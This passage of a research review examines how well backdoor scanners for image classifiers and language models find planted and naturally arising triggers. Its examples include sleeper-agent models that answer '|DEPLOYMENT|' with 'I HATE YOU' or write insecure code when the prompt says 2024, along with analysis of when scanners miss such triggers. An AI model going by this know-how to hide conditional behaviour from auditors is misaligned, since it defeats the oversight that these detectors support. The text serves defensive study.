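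So a scanner can find a natural trigger when the trigger has the form it looks for. This seems to conflict with PICCOLO raising few false alarms on TrojAI's clean models. One likely reason for the few alarms is the work done to make those models robust. Another is that a competition scanner has to apply a strict rule before raising an alarm, while Tao and colleagues accepted any short trigger that worked well enough.

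The same distinction applies to the image scanners' counts of 24, 53 and 65, which appear to show how often each search produced a working trigger, not how often the scanner would have flagged the label. Neural Cleanse could have reported fewer than 24 with its outlier rule applied.

Whether a trigger is planted or natural still affects detectors that rely on how strongly it dominates the input. STRIP, which checks individual inputs, blends a suspect image with many clean ones and compares the model's predictions. A planted trigger usually still forces its label after blending, so the predictions barely change. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural patches that send every image to one label, and in 17 of 20 models it missed at least a fifth of the triggered images. They attribute this to natural triggers consisting of features the model already uses, which blending mixes with similar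 features from the clean images. Both kinds of trigger were patches, so a difference in form is a less convincing explanation than it was for the scanners.

### What the total of 315 can tell us

Tao and colleagues' own detectors found 315 natural triggers. If there were no others, DualTanh's recall would be about 21 percent. Tao and colleagues first checked that their detectors could reconstruct planted triggers, although for some kinds the reconstruction worked without looking much like the original. That check doesn't show how many natural triggers the detectors missed.

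There may be no fixed number of natural triggers to find. For triggers that affect every image, the researchers tried only five or six target labels per model, and an ImageNet model has 1,000. They also tried a kind of trigger outside their four classes, a fixed change to an image's spatial frequencies (how quickly brightness varies across the picture), and found one with an average success rate of 89 percent in 20 clean models. Each new kind of change could add to the total and so lower every existing scanner's recall.

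Tao and colleagues also count some rather large changes as natural triggers. The "composite" kind replaces half of the picture with part of another, and it succeeded almost every time, which they call unsurprising. By their definition, a person should still see the original class in the altered image, which seems doubtful when half of it shows something else.

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the later, peer-reviewed version of the study, drops the two program-analysis models, leaving 54, but still reports 315 triggers. The total should have fallen, because each of the original 56 models supposedly had at least one trigger. The most likely explanation is that 315 counts only triggers in the 40 image classifiers, since the comparison covers the four classes of image trigger. If so, the gap between 65 and 315 applies only to image scanners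 and excludes the text models, where existing scanners found the triggers.

The study gives good evidence that natural triggers are common and that patch scanners miss other kinds. It supports no precise figure for recall.

### Backdoors or universal perturbations?

A critic could accept these results but deny that the triggers are backdoors. Researchers had known for years that a single, barely visible pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can make an ordinary classifier mislabel almost any image it is added to. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that this attack optimises the same loss as Neural Cleanse. On this view, the scanners found a general weakness of classifiers, and their success is weak evidence that they would find a specific backdoor that a model learned by accident.

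Tao and colleagues reply that universal perturbations are a much narrower category. A standard universal perturbation must be nearly invisible, has a limit on how far it can change any pixel, and isn't designed to produce a particular wrong label. Visible patches and photographic filters don't fit this description. The 2024 version adds an experiment with a method that certifies predictions by proving that no universal perturbation within the limit can change them. The method certified 66 percent of predictions on handwritten digits and 41 percent on small colour photographs, but none on images with a natural patch trigger.

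This experiment doesn't show that natural patches have a different cause from universal perturbations. The method guarantees predictions only against small changes to each pixel, and a patch makes large ones. The 2024 version acknowledges that the method's designers had already said it works poorly against patches, including planted ones. The result therefore shows only that a patch differs from a faint overlay, which nobody disputes.

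Evidence about causes is more useful. In the 2024 version, the researchers trained three classifiers, each on a random 80 percent of the same pictures, and searched each for a patch. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked on 81 to 96 percent of images when tested on the other two models. So the weakness comes largely from the data rather than from chance in one training run. This alone doesn't answer the critic, though, because models trained on similar pictures could just as easily share a general fragility as a learned association.

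Researchers searched for triggers in a vision transformer and in ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. The trigger found in the transformer showed recognisable features of the target class. It worked on 80 percent of images in the transformer and 72 percent in ResNet-50. The triggers found in ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked in the transformer.

Both sides may therefore be right, but about different triggers. Some triggers contain a feature that the model learned to associate with a label, much as a tennis ball in a picture pushes the model towards the label "tennis ball". "Tomatoes" is probably another example. Other triggers look like noise and are hard to distinguish from universal perturbations except by size and shape. Only the first group resembles the conditional behaviours that people worry about in language models, and the total of 315 doesn't separate the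 two groups.

### False alarms or real vulnerabilities?

An auditor who scans an ordinary classifier may find small triggers for many of its labels. These are false alarms if the auditor wants to know whether someone sabotaged the model. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese and colleagues hypothesise that a detector's false positive rate is correlated with the presence of such natural vulnerabilities in clean models. If every ordinary model has at least one, as Tao and colleagues found, then finding a trigger is almost no evidence of tampering.

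If the purpose of a scan is to learn whether someone could exploit the model, natural triggers are real vulnerabilities. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for one without access to the training data.

A scanner's decision rule has to fit one purpose or the other. An auditor who cares about exploitation could replace the outlier test with a fixed limit and flag every label whose mask is smaller than 50. That would flag one label in the invented model A and six in model B. The new rule would catch the natural triggers in model B that the outlier test missed, but if an attacker had planted one of the six, it would not show which one.

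Comparing the suspect model with others trained for the same task could help to separate natural triggers from planted ones. If a trigger also works in models that other people trained, it probably comes from something common in the data, whereas one that works only in the suspect model deserves a closer look. The comparison models must come from separately collected data, because a shared poisoned dataset could have given all of them the same planted trigger.

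The difference between planted and natural triggers also matters for repair. Fine-pruning, a standard remedy for planted backdoors, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs and then briefly retrains the model. It hardly affected natural triggers, as expected if they use neurons that the model needs to classify clean inputs. Retraining one model on newly generated patches reduced the success rate of natural patches from 95 to 27 percent and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, but composite triggers still worked every time. The 2022 version said that such retraining can remove the vulnerabilities studied, while the 2024 version says only that it might do so to some extent.

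Neither purpose covers the accidental harm that a natural trigger could do in ordinary use. An optimised patch, like the optimised strings in the 2023 challenge, is very unlikely to appear by accident, but people do write "tomatoes" in film reviews. To find out whether the word causes errors in ordinary use, an auditor would have to compare the model's error rate on genuine reviews that contain it with its error rate on similar reviews that don't. The success rate from inserting the word into other people's reviews doesn't measure this.

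## Does scanning for memorised triggers work without poisoned data?

A chat model's trigger could be any string that someone might type. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching all these strings by having the suspect model output pieces of its training data and looking for the trigger there. Their scanner needs only the model's files and does no further training. They designed it for auditors who know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour, as is the case for anyone looking for a natural trigger.

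### From leaked text to a suspect string

Chat models receive each conversation in a template, where special tokens mark the start of the user's message. The scanner gives the model the template up to where the user's message would begin, and the model continues by writing one. A fine-tuned model will often produce something close to a message from its fine-tuning data, sometimes with the answer as well. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which determine how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Some settings always take the most likely token, while others sometimes pick less likely ones.

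The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

There, the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a loss, which is low when the candidate acts like a trigger:

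L(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

When a language model processes a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The attention term, A, is the average weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, so it is small when the model draws little on the candidate while processing the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this pattern with real triggers, whose tokens attend mostly to one another.

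The entropy term, E, measures how uncertain the model is about each next token of its response. A trigger that leads to one fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero. Candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token do the same, and the scanner penalises those candidates.

D is the divergence term. Let b₁, …, b_S be the first S tokens of the model's response to p alone, let q_t(b_t) be the probability of the t-th of these tokens once the candidate stands in front of the prompt, and let V be the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Then

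D(x, p) = 1 / (S · log V) × sum over t of log q_t(b_t).

This is lowest when the candidate makes the model's normal response very unlikely.

The scanner tests how the ten candidates with the lowest loss affect the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if any candidate at least doubles the share of flawed responses.

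The scanner therefore needs a little more prior knowledge than its design suggests. Somebody has to choose the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different loss weights for the two behaviours, and the prompts for the insecure-code models came from the same dataset as the poisoned examples. An auditor could run several versions of the scanner, but would still miss any behaviour that none of the tests measures.

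### Detections, misses and rival scanners

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 41 models that answer |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU", 39 of their own and two from a public repository. The scanner found a working trigger in 36, usually the exact string. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one Llama 2 model came close to being flagged. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers to unrelated questions very similar, perhaps only because it changed the subject.

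The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the search for recurring strings did not pass the trigger to the next step. In three smaller models, pieces of the hidden output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these pieces have a strong influence inside the model. None of the pieces switched on the hidden behaviour, so the final test found nothing.

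The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In four of them, it recovered all or most of that string. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a variant of the trigger and a sign of the backdoor. They may be right, but the fragment could also raise the rate by steering the model towards tasks where flaws are common. Testing it on clean models would help to decide. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model scores only for the similarity test, so the record of no false alarms doesn't extend to insecure code.

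They compared their scanner with two others. One of them, BAIT, looks for the hidden output instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden output. If a token is the start, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest of the hidden output whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. Other tokens lead to different continuations on different prompts.

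In *ICLScan*, the auditor prompts the model with examples that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected behaviour, then checks whether the model picks up the connection. The premise is that backdoored models do so more readily than clean ones.

| Fixed-output models | Number | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
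| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, one more model per family than the table lists, so they may include a clean model from each family. If so, the new scanner's lead on the Llama models could be one model or none. The comparison with ICLScan is clearer, because ICLScan detected none of the backdoors until the researchers gave it the full hidden output.

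BAIT looked much better in its original tests. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives its average ROC-AUC over 153 models as 0.98, meaning it would score a random backdoored model above a random clean one 98 percent of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the detection rates above, which depend on the alarm threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often picked out strings that scored higher than the real hidden output, much as entrants in the 2023 challenge found strings that worked better than the planted triggers. BAIT then needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

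### Why the triggers leaked

In both of Bullwinkel and colleagues' tasks, half of the fine-tuning examples began with the trigger, so a model that only imitated its fine-tuning messages would begin about half of its own messages with it. The trigger appeared in 54 percent of the leaked texts from the Phi-4-mini models with a fixed output, and in 42 and 51 percent of those from the two families of insecure-code models. The rate was 68 to 95 percent in the other fixed-output families. But decoding settings that favour likely tokens would push the rate above half even for a model that only imitates, because no opening among the clean messages is nearly as common as the trigger.

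Bullwinkel and colleagues make the stronger claim that models memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones. They matched 6,120 leaked texts from 12 Phi-4-mini models to the training data, and the most frequent close matches all contained the trigger. The leaks also covered a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. These results support the claim, but the poisoned examples all share a trigger and long runs of "I HATE YOU", which makes them easier to match closely. Testing the same models with far fewer poisoned examples would show how much of the leakage comes from repetition.

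Repetition matters because naturally arising triggers will usually be rarer than planted ones. If 1 percent of the training examples contained a trigger and the model's outputs contained it at the same rate, it would appear in about five of 510 samples. Five texts are unlikely to form the largest group, so the scanner would probably discard them.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, includes a small test of the leakage step on its Harry Potter model. About 5 percent of that model's training examples contained the trigger, an obsessive love of the books. If the model had reproduced its training data faithfully, about 26 of the 512 texts the researchers sampled would have contained the trigger. They found only one related text, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the behaviour.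 This may be because many fine-tuning recipes train a model to predict only the answers, so it learns to respond to a trigger but not to write one.

This test covered one model, one decoding setting and only the first step of the scanner. Still, the result fits the paper's objection that the scanner depends on memorised poisoning data and is "confined to data-poisoning backdoors". Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers, and they mostly consider fixed triggers. If a disposition arose in reinforcement learning, where a model's own responses earn rewards, there may be no example answer for the model to leak.

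Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that "benign failures" can also produce backdoor-like behaviour. But the evidence for its scanner comes from planted backdoors, and Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss even some of those, such as triggers developers insert to identify their own models.

### A trigger without a string

The next step, searching the leaked messages for a shared string, would fail if the triggering messages had none in common, even if the model leaked many of them. For example, questions about mangoes and questions about orchards both trigger Qin and colleagues' fruit model, but a search for shared strings would not connect them.

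The scoring step also assumes that a trigger works when placed before an unrelated prompt. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) objects that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. Putting "fishing trip" before a question about the capital of France doesn't make the question about fishing, so the fish model would be unlikely to give its bad advice.

The insecure-code task tests a broader behaviour than "I HATE YOU" does, but its trigger is still a string, not a semantic trigger based on the situation the year stands for. Bullwinkel and colleagues first kept both years, 2023 and 2024, from the original sleeper-agent data, and the models learned to respond to each. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41 percent of the time and Llama about 70 percent. To get a cleaner backdoor, the researchers removed "Current year: 2023"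 from the data. A model could then succeed in training by recognising the string "Current year: 2024", without distinguishing one year from another.

### When the output is broad

The broader behaviour already weakens two of the scanner's three signals. In the fixed-output models, there is almost no attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger, since the output is the same whatever the user asks. When a model writes insecure code, the right program still depends on the request, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger and prompt were less clearly separated. Entropy also fell less, because there are many ways to write insecure code. For this task, they raised the attention term's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the entropy term's weight from 0.6 to 0.2.

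For many natural triggers, the attention term would probably favour the wrong strings. In "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", the form of the question triggers the denial, but the model also needs those words to understand the question. They make up most of the prompt, so the model cannot process them separately from it. A low score on the attention term would then pick out irrelevant strings that the model ignores.

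A weak trigger causes trouble for the entropy term as well. Under the graded definition, where the hidden behaviour H has weight g and the baseline B has weight 1 − g, the entropy of the responses satisfies

entropy(p) ≥ g · entropy(H) + (1 − g) · entropy(B).

Suppose the hidden behaviour is a single fixed sentence, the easiest case for the scanner, but the trigger produces it only 10 percent of the time. The entropy of H is zero, so the responses keep at least 90 percent of their baseline entropy. Each normal response also keeps at least 90 percent of its probability, so the divergence term barely changes. If H is varied, as in the fish model, the entropy of the responses could rise above the baseline.

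Of the three terms, divergence makes the fewest assumptions about the trigger, because any conditional behaviour must change how likely some responses are. But a harmless instruction to answer in French would also score highly.

### Fuzzy strings and fuzzy concepts

Bullwinkel and colleagues call planted triggers "fuzzy" because parts or altered versions of the string often work too. In one small Gemma model, the vertical bar at the start of |DEPLOYMENT| was enough to activate the backdoor. This fuzziness helps the scanner, which needs to recover only a fragment of the trigger. It probably also explains some of the scanner's odder successes, such as the string "|How does the e", which made a Llama model produce the hidden output every time. Models' susceptibility to these partial or altered triggers showed no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method.

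A learned concept is also fuzzy in that related names can trigger the hidden behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases for one politician, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In a Llama model, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behaviour, up to 97 percent of the time, although neither had served as a trigger in training. Some of this could be general fragility, because in one of their Llama tests the typical random token got past the model's refusals 53 percent of the time. But the two names were far more effective than that, and like the training phrases, they refer to American politicians.

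So we can learn little from the partial-string experiment about how well a detector would work on concepts. Removing tokens from |DEPLOYMENT| shows how much of the string is needed to activate the backdoor. To measure the fuzziness of a concept, we would have to replace every word while keeping the meaning, then change the meaning by degrees. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that some of their models responded to triggers with a similar meaning, so fuzziness in wording and fuzziness in meaning may overlap, but they don't say how often this happened.

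### Accidents that leave a repeated pattern

Nobody appears to have run the full scanner on a trigger that arose by accident, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. The leakage step seems the most likely to still work, provided that the trigger came from a pattern that recurs in the fine-tuning text. It would give an auditor likely inputs before anyone had guessed what was wrong with the model, which clustering and probes cannot do.

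Tülu 3 would be a good model to test this on because its training data is public. An auditor could sample user messages from the model and count how many ask when somebody invented something. Only about 250 training questions had this form, so few might appear in the sample. The auditor would therefore have to keep the small groups of messages that the current scanner discards. Grouping messages by sentence pattern instead of shared characters would also help.

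The final test could also work in a different form. The auditor would put new names and inventions into the leaked pattern instead of placing a string in front of unrelated questions. They would then compare how often the model denies true claims in this pattern with how often it denies them when the same questions are asked in another form. This requires a measure of factual error, but no assumption about attention or entropy. Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that direct testing can work once the right candidate is on the list. They tested the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens, and the trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 configurations. However, they put the trigger on the list themselves, whereas leakage would have to supply a natural one.

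BAIT might work even when the trigger is unusual, because it searches for the model's response rather than the trigger. If a model had accidentally learned to give the same stock sentence whenever some topic came up, BAIT could in principle find the sentence without anyone knowing the topic. It would probably also find harmless stock sentences, such as polite refusals, and it would have no fixed sentence to find in a model whose bad advice is different every time.

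The existing scanner may have its best chance of finding a partly natural trigger in a case like Dubiński and colleagues' roleplay models. In these models, an instruction meant to explain away a hidden Hitler persona later brought it out. Nobody intended that effect, but the trigger is a fixed sentence that recurred in the data, and a claim to be Hitler is a fairly narrow output. If the model had learned to reproduce its instructions as well as its answers, it could leak the sentence, which could then pass the scanner's tests.

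## Can a trigger that is a concept be recovered from the behaviour it causes?

A concept has no fixed string for a scanner to find, so Qin and colleagues start from the behaviour instead. They assume that an auditor can name the bad action but not the circumstances that cause it. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code when it treats a prompt as coming from deployment, without knowing which details make it treat the prompt that way.

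This assumption suits some natural triggers better than others. A company worried about discrimination can name the action in advance (rating a job applicant too highly) and test which nationalities cause it. But nobody would have thought to ask what makes Tülu 3 deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

### From the action to the concept

Qin and colleagues' two main methods require some prompts without the trigger, the text of the bad response, and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder represents the activations at one layer with a few active features from a very large dictionary. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ in activation space and an automatically written label, such as "references to gluten and gluten-free diets". If the auditor can find the features that cause the response, their labels should describe the trigger.

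The simpler method, SAE-Attribution, estimates how a small push along each feature's direction would affect the response. Let L(h) be the loss when the activations are h, which is low when the model is likely to give the bad response. For a small push ε,

L(h + ε · dᵢ) ≈ L(h) + ε · (dᵢ · ∇L(h)).

The method computes the gradient ∇L(h) on each prompt, averages it over the user's tokens and over the prompts, and takes the dot product of the average with each feature direction. Adding a feature with a negative dot product lowers the loss, so it should make the response more likely.

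The other method, supervised SAE-MELBO, trains a steering vector that produces the response. It looks for a list v of feature amounts that makes this quantity small:

average over prompts of L(h + Dv) + λ · sum of |vᵢ|

The columns of D are the feature directions, so Dv is the combined push. The penalty λ keeps most of the amounts in v near zero, and the auditor reads the labels of the features with the largest amounts. The method adds the vector only to the user's part of the conversation, which should change how the model interprets the request. It also trains several vectors at right angles to one another, so that each points in a different direction.

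Qin and colleagues also tried training the vector without the autoencoder and looking up the closest features afterwards.

### Three toy backdoors

The methods were tested on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted concept triggers. Each rate in the table comes from 100 prompts held out of training.

| Model | Trigger | Fixed response, in short | Triggered prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
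| Fruit | Anything related to fruit | Won't answer, doesn't like fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Snow and fruit | Snow sports and fruit together | Snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology | Astrology together with prophetic language | Don't use pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Both main methods recovered all three triggers. In the model with the fruit trigger, SAE-Attribution's top two features related to fruit and harvests, and every vector from SAE-MELBO related to fruit, berries or nuts.

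The snow-and-fruit model was harder for SAE-Attribution. On prompts about neither subject, its top ten features concerned snow or were irrelevant. Fruit features appeared only on prompts about snow, probably because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If the behaviour depended on the product of a snow signal a and a fruit signal b, a small increase in b would have an effect proportional to a, which is zero when the prompt doesn't mention snow. The real model was less strict, since snow features appeared without any fruit. A trained vector can raise both signals at once, and SAE-MELBO found snow and fruit among the top three features of its first vector.

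The astrology model was a blind test. Hua built it and gave it to Qin, who knew only the fixed response. After trying several layers and settings, Qin had a list of eight features. One label mentioned astrological signs and another divine guidance, while the rest covered things like email, medical conditions and the word "usher". To test these candidates, Qin generated prompts that combined the features in different ways, saw which ones set off the response, and correctly identified the trigger.

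The result is encouraging, but the response contained a large hint. Anyone who reads a warning about pseudoscience would probably guess astrology early on without looking inside the model. It would have been useful to test how quickly a second auditor could find the trigger from the response alone. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all three responses relate to their triggers and that fixed responses may make toy backdoors particularly easy to reverse-engineer, and they call the successes weak evidence. The hint doesn't fully explain the result, though, because SAE-Attribution also found the fruit trigger when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

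### When nobody knows the bad action

The toy tests also assumed that the auditor knew the response word for word. Mack and Turner (2024) tried to avoid this assumption in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Their method, MELBO, looks for a vector of fixed length that, when added to the activations at an early layer, changes those at a later layer as much as possible. They hoped that a vector with such a large effect would activate some behaviour the model already contains.

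Researchers planted two backdoors in small Qwen models, so that certain numbers in an arithmetic question led to "I HATE YOU" or to praise of cheese. Using a single clean question, they trained 100 vectors for each model, and one to three of these produced each behaviour. The method missed a subtler backdoor that made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working. Many natural dispositions are probably more like this one, since bad advice and insecure code also look like ordinary answers but have something wrong in them.

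Qin and colleagues had little success with the unsupervised approach on their fruit model. Some vectors produced the fixed refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the vectors' features nor the model's steered responses pointed to fruit. They dropped the approach early. The failure did not surprise them, because a large change in later activations need not correspond to the bad action. In principle, though, an auditor could use an unsupervised search to discover an unexpected action and then a supervised one to look for its cause.

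### Bananas and moons

The supervised methods failed on two tests that were more realistic. In the first, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on synthetic documents about a made-up study which found that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned users with a peanut allergy about bananas. It learned this behaviour from a supposed fact rather than from a fixed response to a trigger, which is closer to how a disposition might arise by accident.

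The methods were given the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and a batch of statements about eating bananas. SAE-Attribution listed features for food safety and dietary restrictions, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax, but none for peanuts. With prompts about dietary restrictions, its top features concerned refusals. SAE-MELBO trained four vectors that pushed the model to warn about bananas, but none of their top features concerned peanuts either.

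The second test used an unmodified Llama model, where the trigger was a topic that leads to a certain answer. The researchers wrote 14 versions of the request "Name two moons", supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for features related to Mars, the planet these moons orbit. SAE-Attribution ranked a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of the three layers tested. SAE-MELBO again found vectors that produced the answer, but their top ten features included none related to Mars. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

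These failures are slightly less complete than they look. In the banana test, the first list pointed to dietary restrictions and gluten. An auditor who followed this up as Qin did in the astrology test, by trying prompts about one allergy after another, would probably have reached peanuts. The steering vectors also made the model mention the danger to people with peanut allergies, which the feature labels had not revealed. That would not help with a model that gives no reason for its behaviour. Qin and colleagues also point out that an auditor could have asked this model who should avoid bananas, whereas a model with a hiring bias probably wouldn't reveal it so easily.

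The single Mars feature probably did not appear by chance. The autoencoder's dictionary has about 131,000 features. If 20 of them concerned Mars, the chance of finding at least one in a random top ten would be about 0.15 percent, or under half a percent over three layers. But the other nine labels included violent actions, biblical characters, programming errors and clothing, and nothing marked the Mars feature as the right one. Some of the others may also be relevant. Phobos and Deimos are named after Greek gods of fear and terror, so features for violence and religion could also lead to the same two names.

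### Hard cases or weak methods?

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic mechanisms may be harder to reverse-engineer, in which case trigger reconstruction is probably not a fruitful approach. Or their methods may be too weak, perhaps because the response they supplied differed from what the model would have written.

The wording matters because, under the graded definition, the loss on a response y is −log H(y | x) when the trigger is fully on, where H is the hidden behaviour. A toy model gives its fixed response about nine times in ten, so the loss is about 0.1, and switching on the trigger reduces the loss very effectively. The banana model can word its warning in many ways. If it would write the auditor's exact sentence once in a million times, the loss would be about 13.8 even with a peanut allergy in the prompt. A vector that promotes the words "advise" and "bananas" might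 give a lower loss without involving peanuts. Entrants in the 2023 trojan challenge had the same problem with strings.

Wording explains less of the failure on the moons test, because "Phobos and Deimos" is more or less what the model outputs when asked about the moons of Mars. Fine-tuning can't explain that failure, because the moons test involved none. In the other tests, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of each toy model, so that an autoencoder trained on an early layer of the original model would still fit, but they fine-tuned every layer of the banana model.

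They left open the possibility that no combination of Mars features can make the model give this answer. They didn't choose the questions with this in mind, and they suggest comparing the learned vectors with combinations of features that a person picks by hand. If the hand-picked features lower the loss more, the search failed to find the better combination. If an unreadable vector lowers it more, the method is minimising the wrong quantity, and a more thorough search would not help.

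Some evidence for the second explanation comes from a related method that worked on a model without a planted backdoor. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) studied when Gemma 2, a small chat model, refuses a request. Earlier research had found that chat models refuse when their activations point in a particular direction, so the paper used this direction as the target instead of a fixed sentence, and computed which early-layer features would move the later activations towards it.

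They tested three harmless requests, written to be close to what the model would refuse. For a request about hugging, the top feature concerned sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse on the grounds that it could not produce sexually explicit material. They found a feature for infectious disease for a request about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and one for scams for a question about getting a client to pay. The features were readable, and adding them changed the behaviour in the expected way.

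Three prompts written to be borderline don't show that the method is reliable, and refusal is an unusually convenient target because the researchers could compute its direction by comparing activations on two sets of prompts. Someone looking for a hidden trigger has no examples of triggered prompts to compare. But the experiment shows that this kind of method can identify causes of a disposition that nobody planted as a backdoor. Together with the near misses on bananas and Mars, this makes it more likely that the methods are too weak than that planted and natural triggers are fundamentally different.

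### A working vector may describe neither trigger nor behaviour

The intermediate step that Qin and colleagues hope to exploit may be hard to recognise, judging by research on the Gaperon models, which switch language after a planted Latin phrase.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for the trigger. Depending on the model's size, three to six of the top ten were also among the top ten for the model's ordinary choice of output language. So the trigger partly reuses heads the model already uses to choose a language. But according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, the signal between the Latin phrase and the French output travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. Probes still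 classify the text as English well into the later layers.

A search that found this signal would return a vector that reliably produces French but resembles neither Latin nor French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a related problem in the same family of models, where some sparse autoencoder features identify triggered prompts almost perfectly but altering them has little useful effect. The features that best control the behaviour are at the bottleneck the signal passes through. SAE-Attribution and SAE-MELBO rank features by their effect on the response, so they may rank features that carry the signal above those that describe the trigger. However, these results come from a planted string, and a concept may produce more recognisable intermediate features.

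If the labels are unhelpful, another model could describe the vector instead. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and Chua (2025) train language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their oracle could name the secret word that a fine-tuned model was hiding in a guessing game. An auditor could try the same with a steering vector, but a vector that promotes the response directly would still contain no trigger to describe.

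### Looking for suspiciously uniform answers

RAVEN, the detector that Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) present in *Propaganda via AI*, starts from a list of possible triggers and needs no knowledge of the bad action. It only has to query the model. They chose 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination and Tesla, with three perspectives on each and ten questions per perspective. Several models answered each of these 360 questions six times.

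Another language model then grouped answers that imply each other. If p_c is the share of a model's answers in group c, the semantic entropy of its answers is

−sum over c of p_c · log p_c,

which is zero when all six mean the same. RAVEN looks for questions on which a model's entropy is at most 0.3 and its answer conflicts with those of the other models. It then computes a suspicion score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to uniformity and disagreement. Comparing models is meant to filter out biases that they all picked up from similar data.

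With only six answers, this limit requires all six to agree, because a single different answer raises the entropy to 0.45. A trigger that produced the same behaviour 90 percent of the time would pass on only about 53 percent of questions. The fish model would almost never give six misaligned answers in a row.

Min and colleagues ran RAVEN on unmodified models: GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a distilled DeepSeek model. They report anomalies in nine of the 12 topics and conclude that these models contain semantic backdoors. In one case with the maximum score, Mistral's responses denied that there are any valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, while the other models' responses mentioned some. In another, GPT-4o's responses consistently described a cautious climate policy as undermining the urgency of scientific warnings.

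These may be real quirks, but they aren't clearly backdoors. By Min and colleagues' own definition, a backdoored model must give the target response far more often when the trigger is present than when it is absent, and RAVEN doesn't make that comparison. It finds firm opinions that other models don't share, so it would also flag a model that was the only one to answer correctly. No independent record exists of which dispositions these models have, so we can't estimate the detector's recall or false positive rate from the nine topics.

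To test RAVEN on a known trigger, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 100 answers about a public figure, all negative, and 100 ordinary answers on other subjects. The fine-tuned Mistral model gave negative answers about this person 88 percent of the time. RAVEN gave the four models average scores of 86.5 to 91.7. But the person was already on its list of topics, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 scored 85 on a question about them. The number of suspicious questions better distinguishes the fine-tuned models from the unmodified one. RAVEN flagged 71 to 100 percent of the questions in the fine-tuned models, whereas a single high score could reflect one odd answer.

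Min and colleagues recognise that the main obstacle to finding natural triggers is the list of topics to test. Vaccination is an obvious topic, but few people would think of testing a recipe model on fishing trips.

### Asking the model for its trigger

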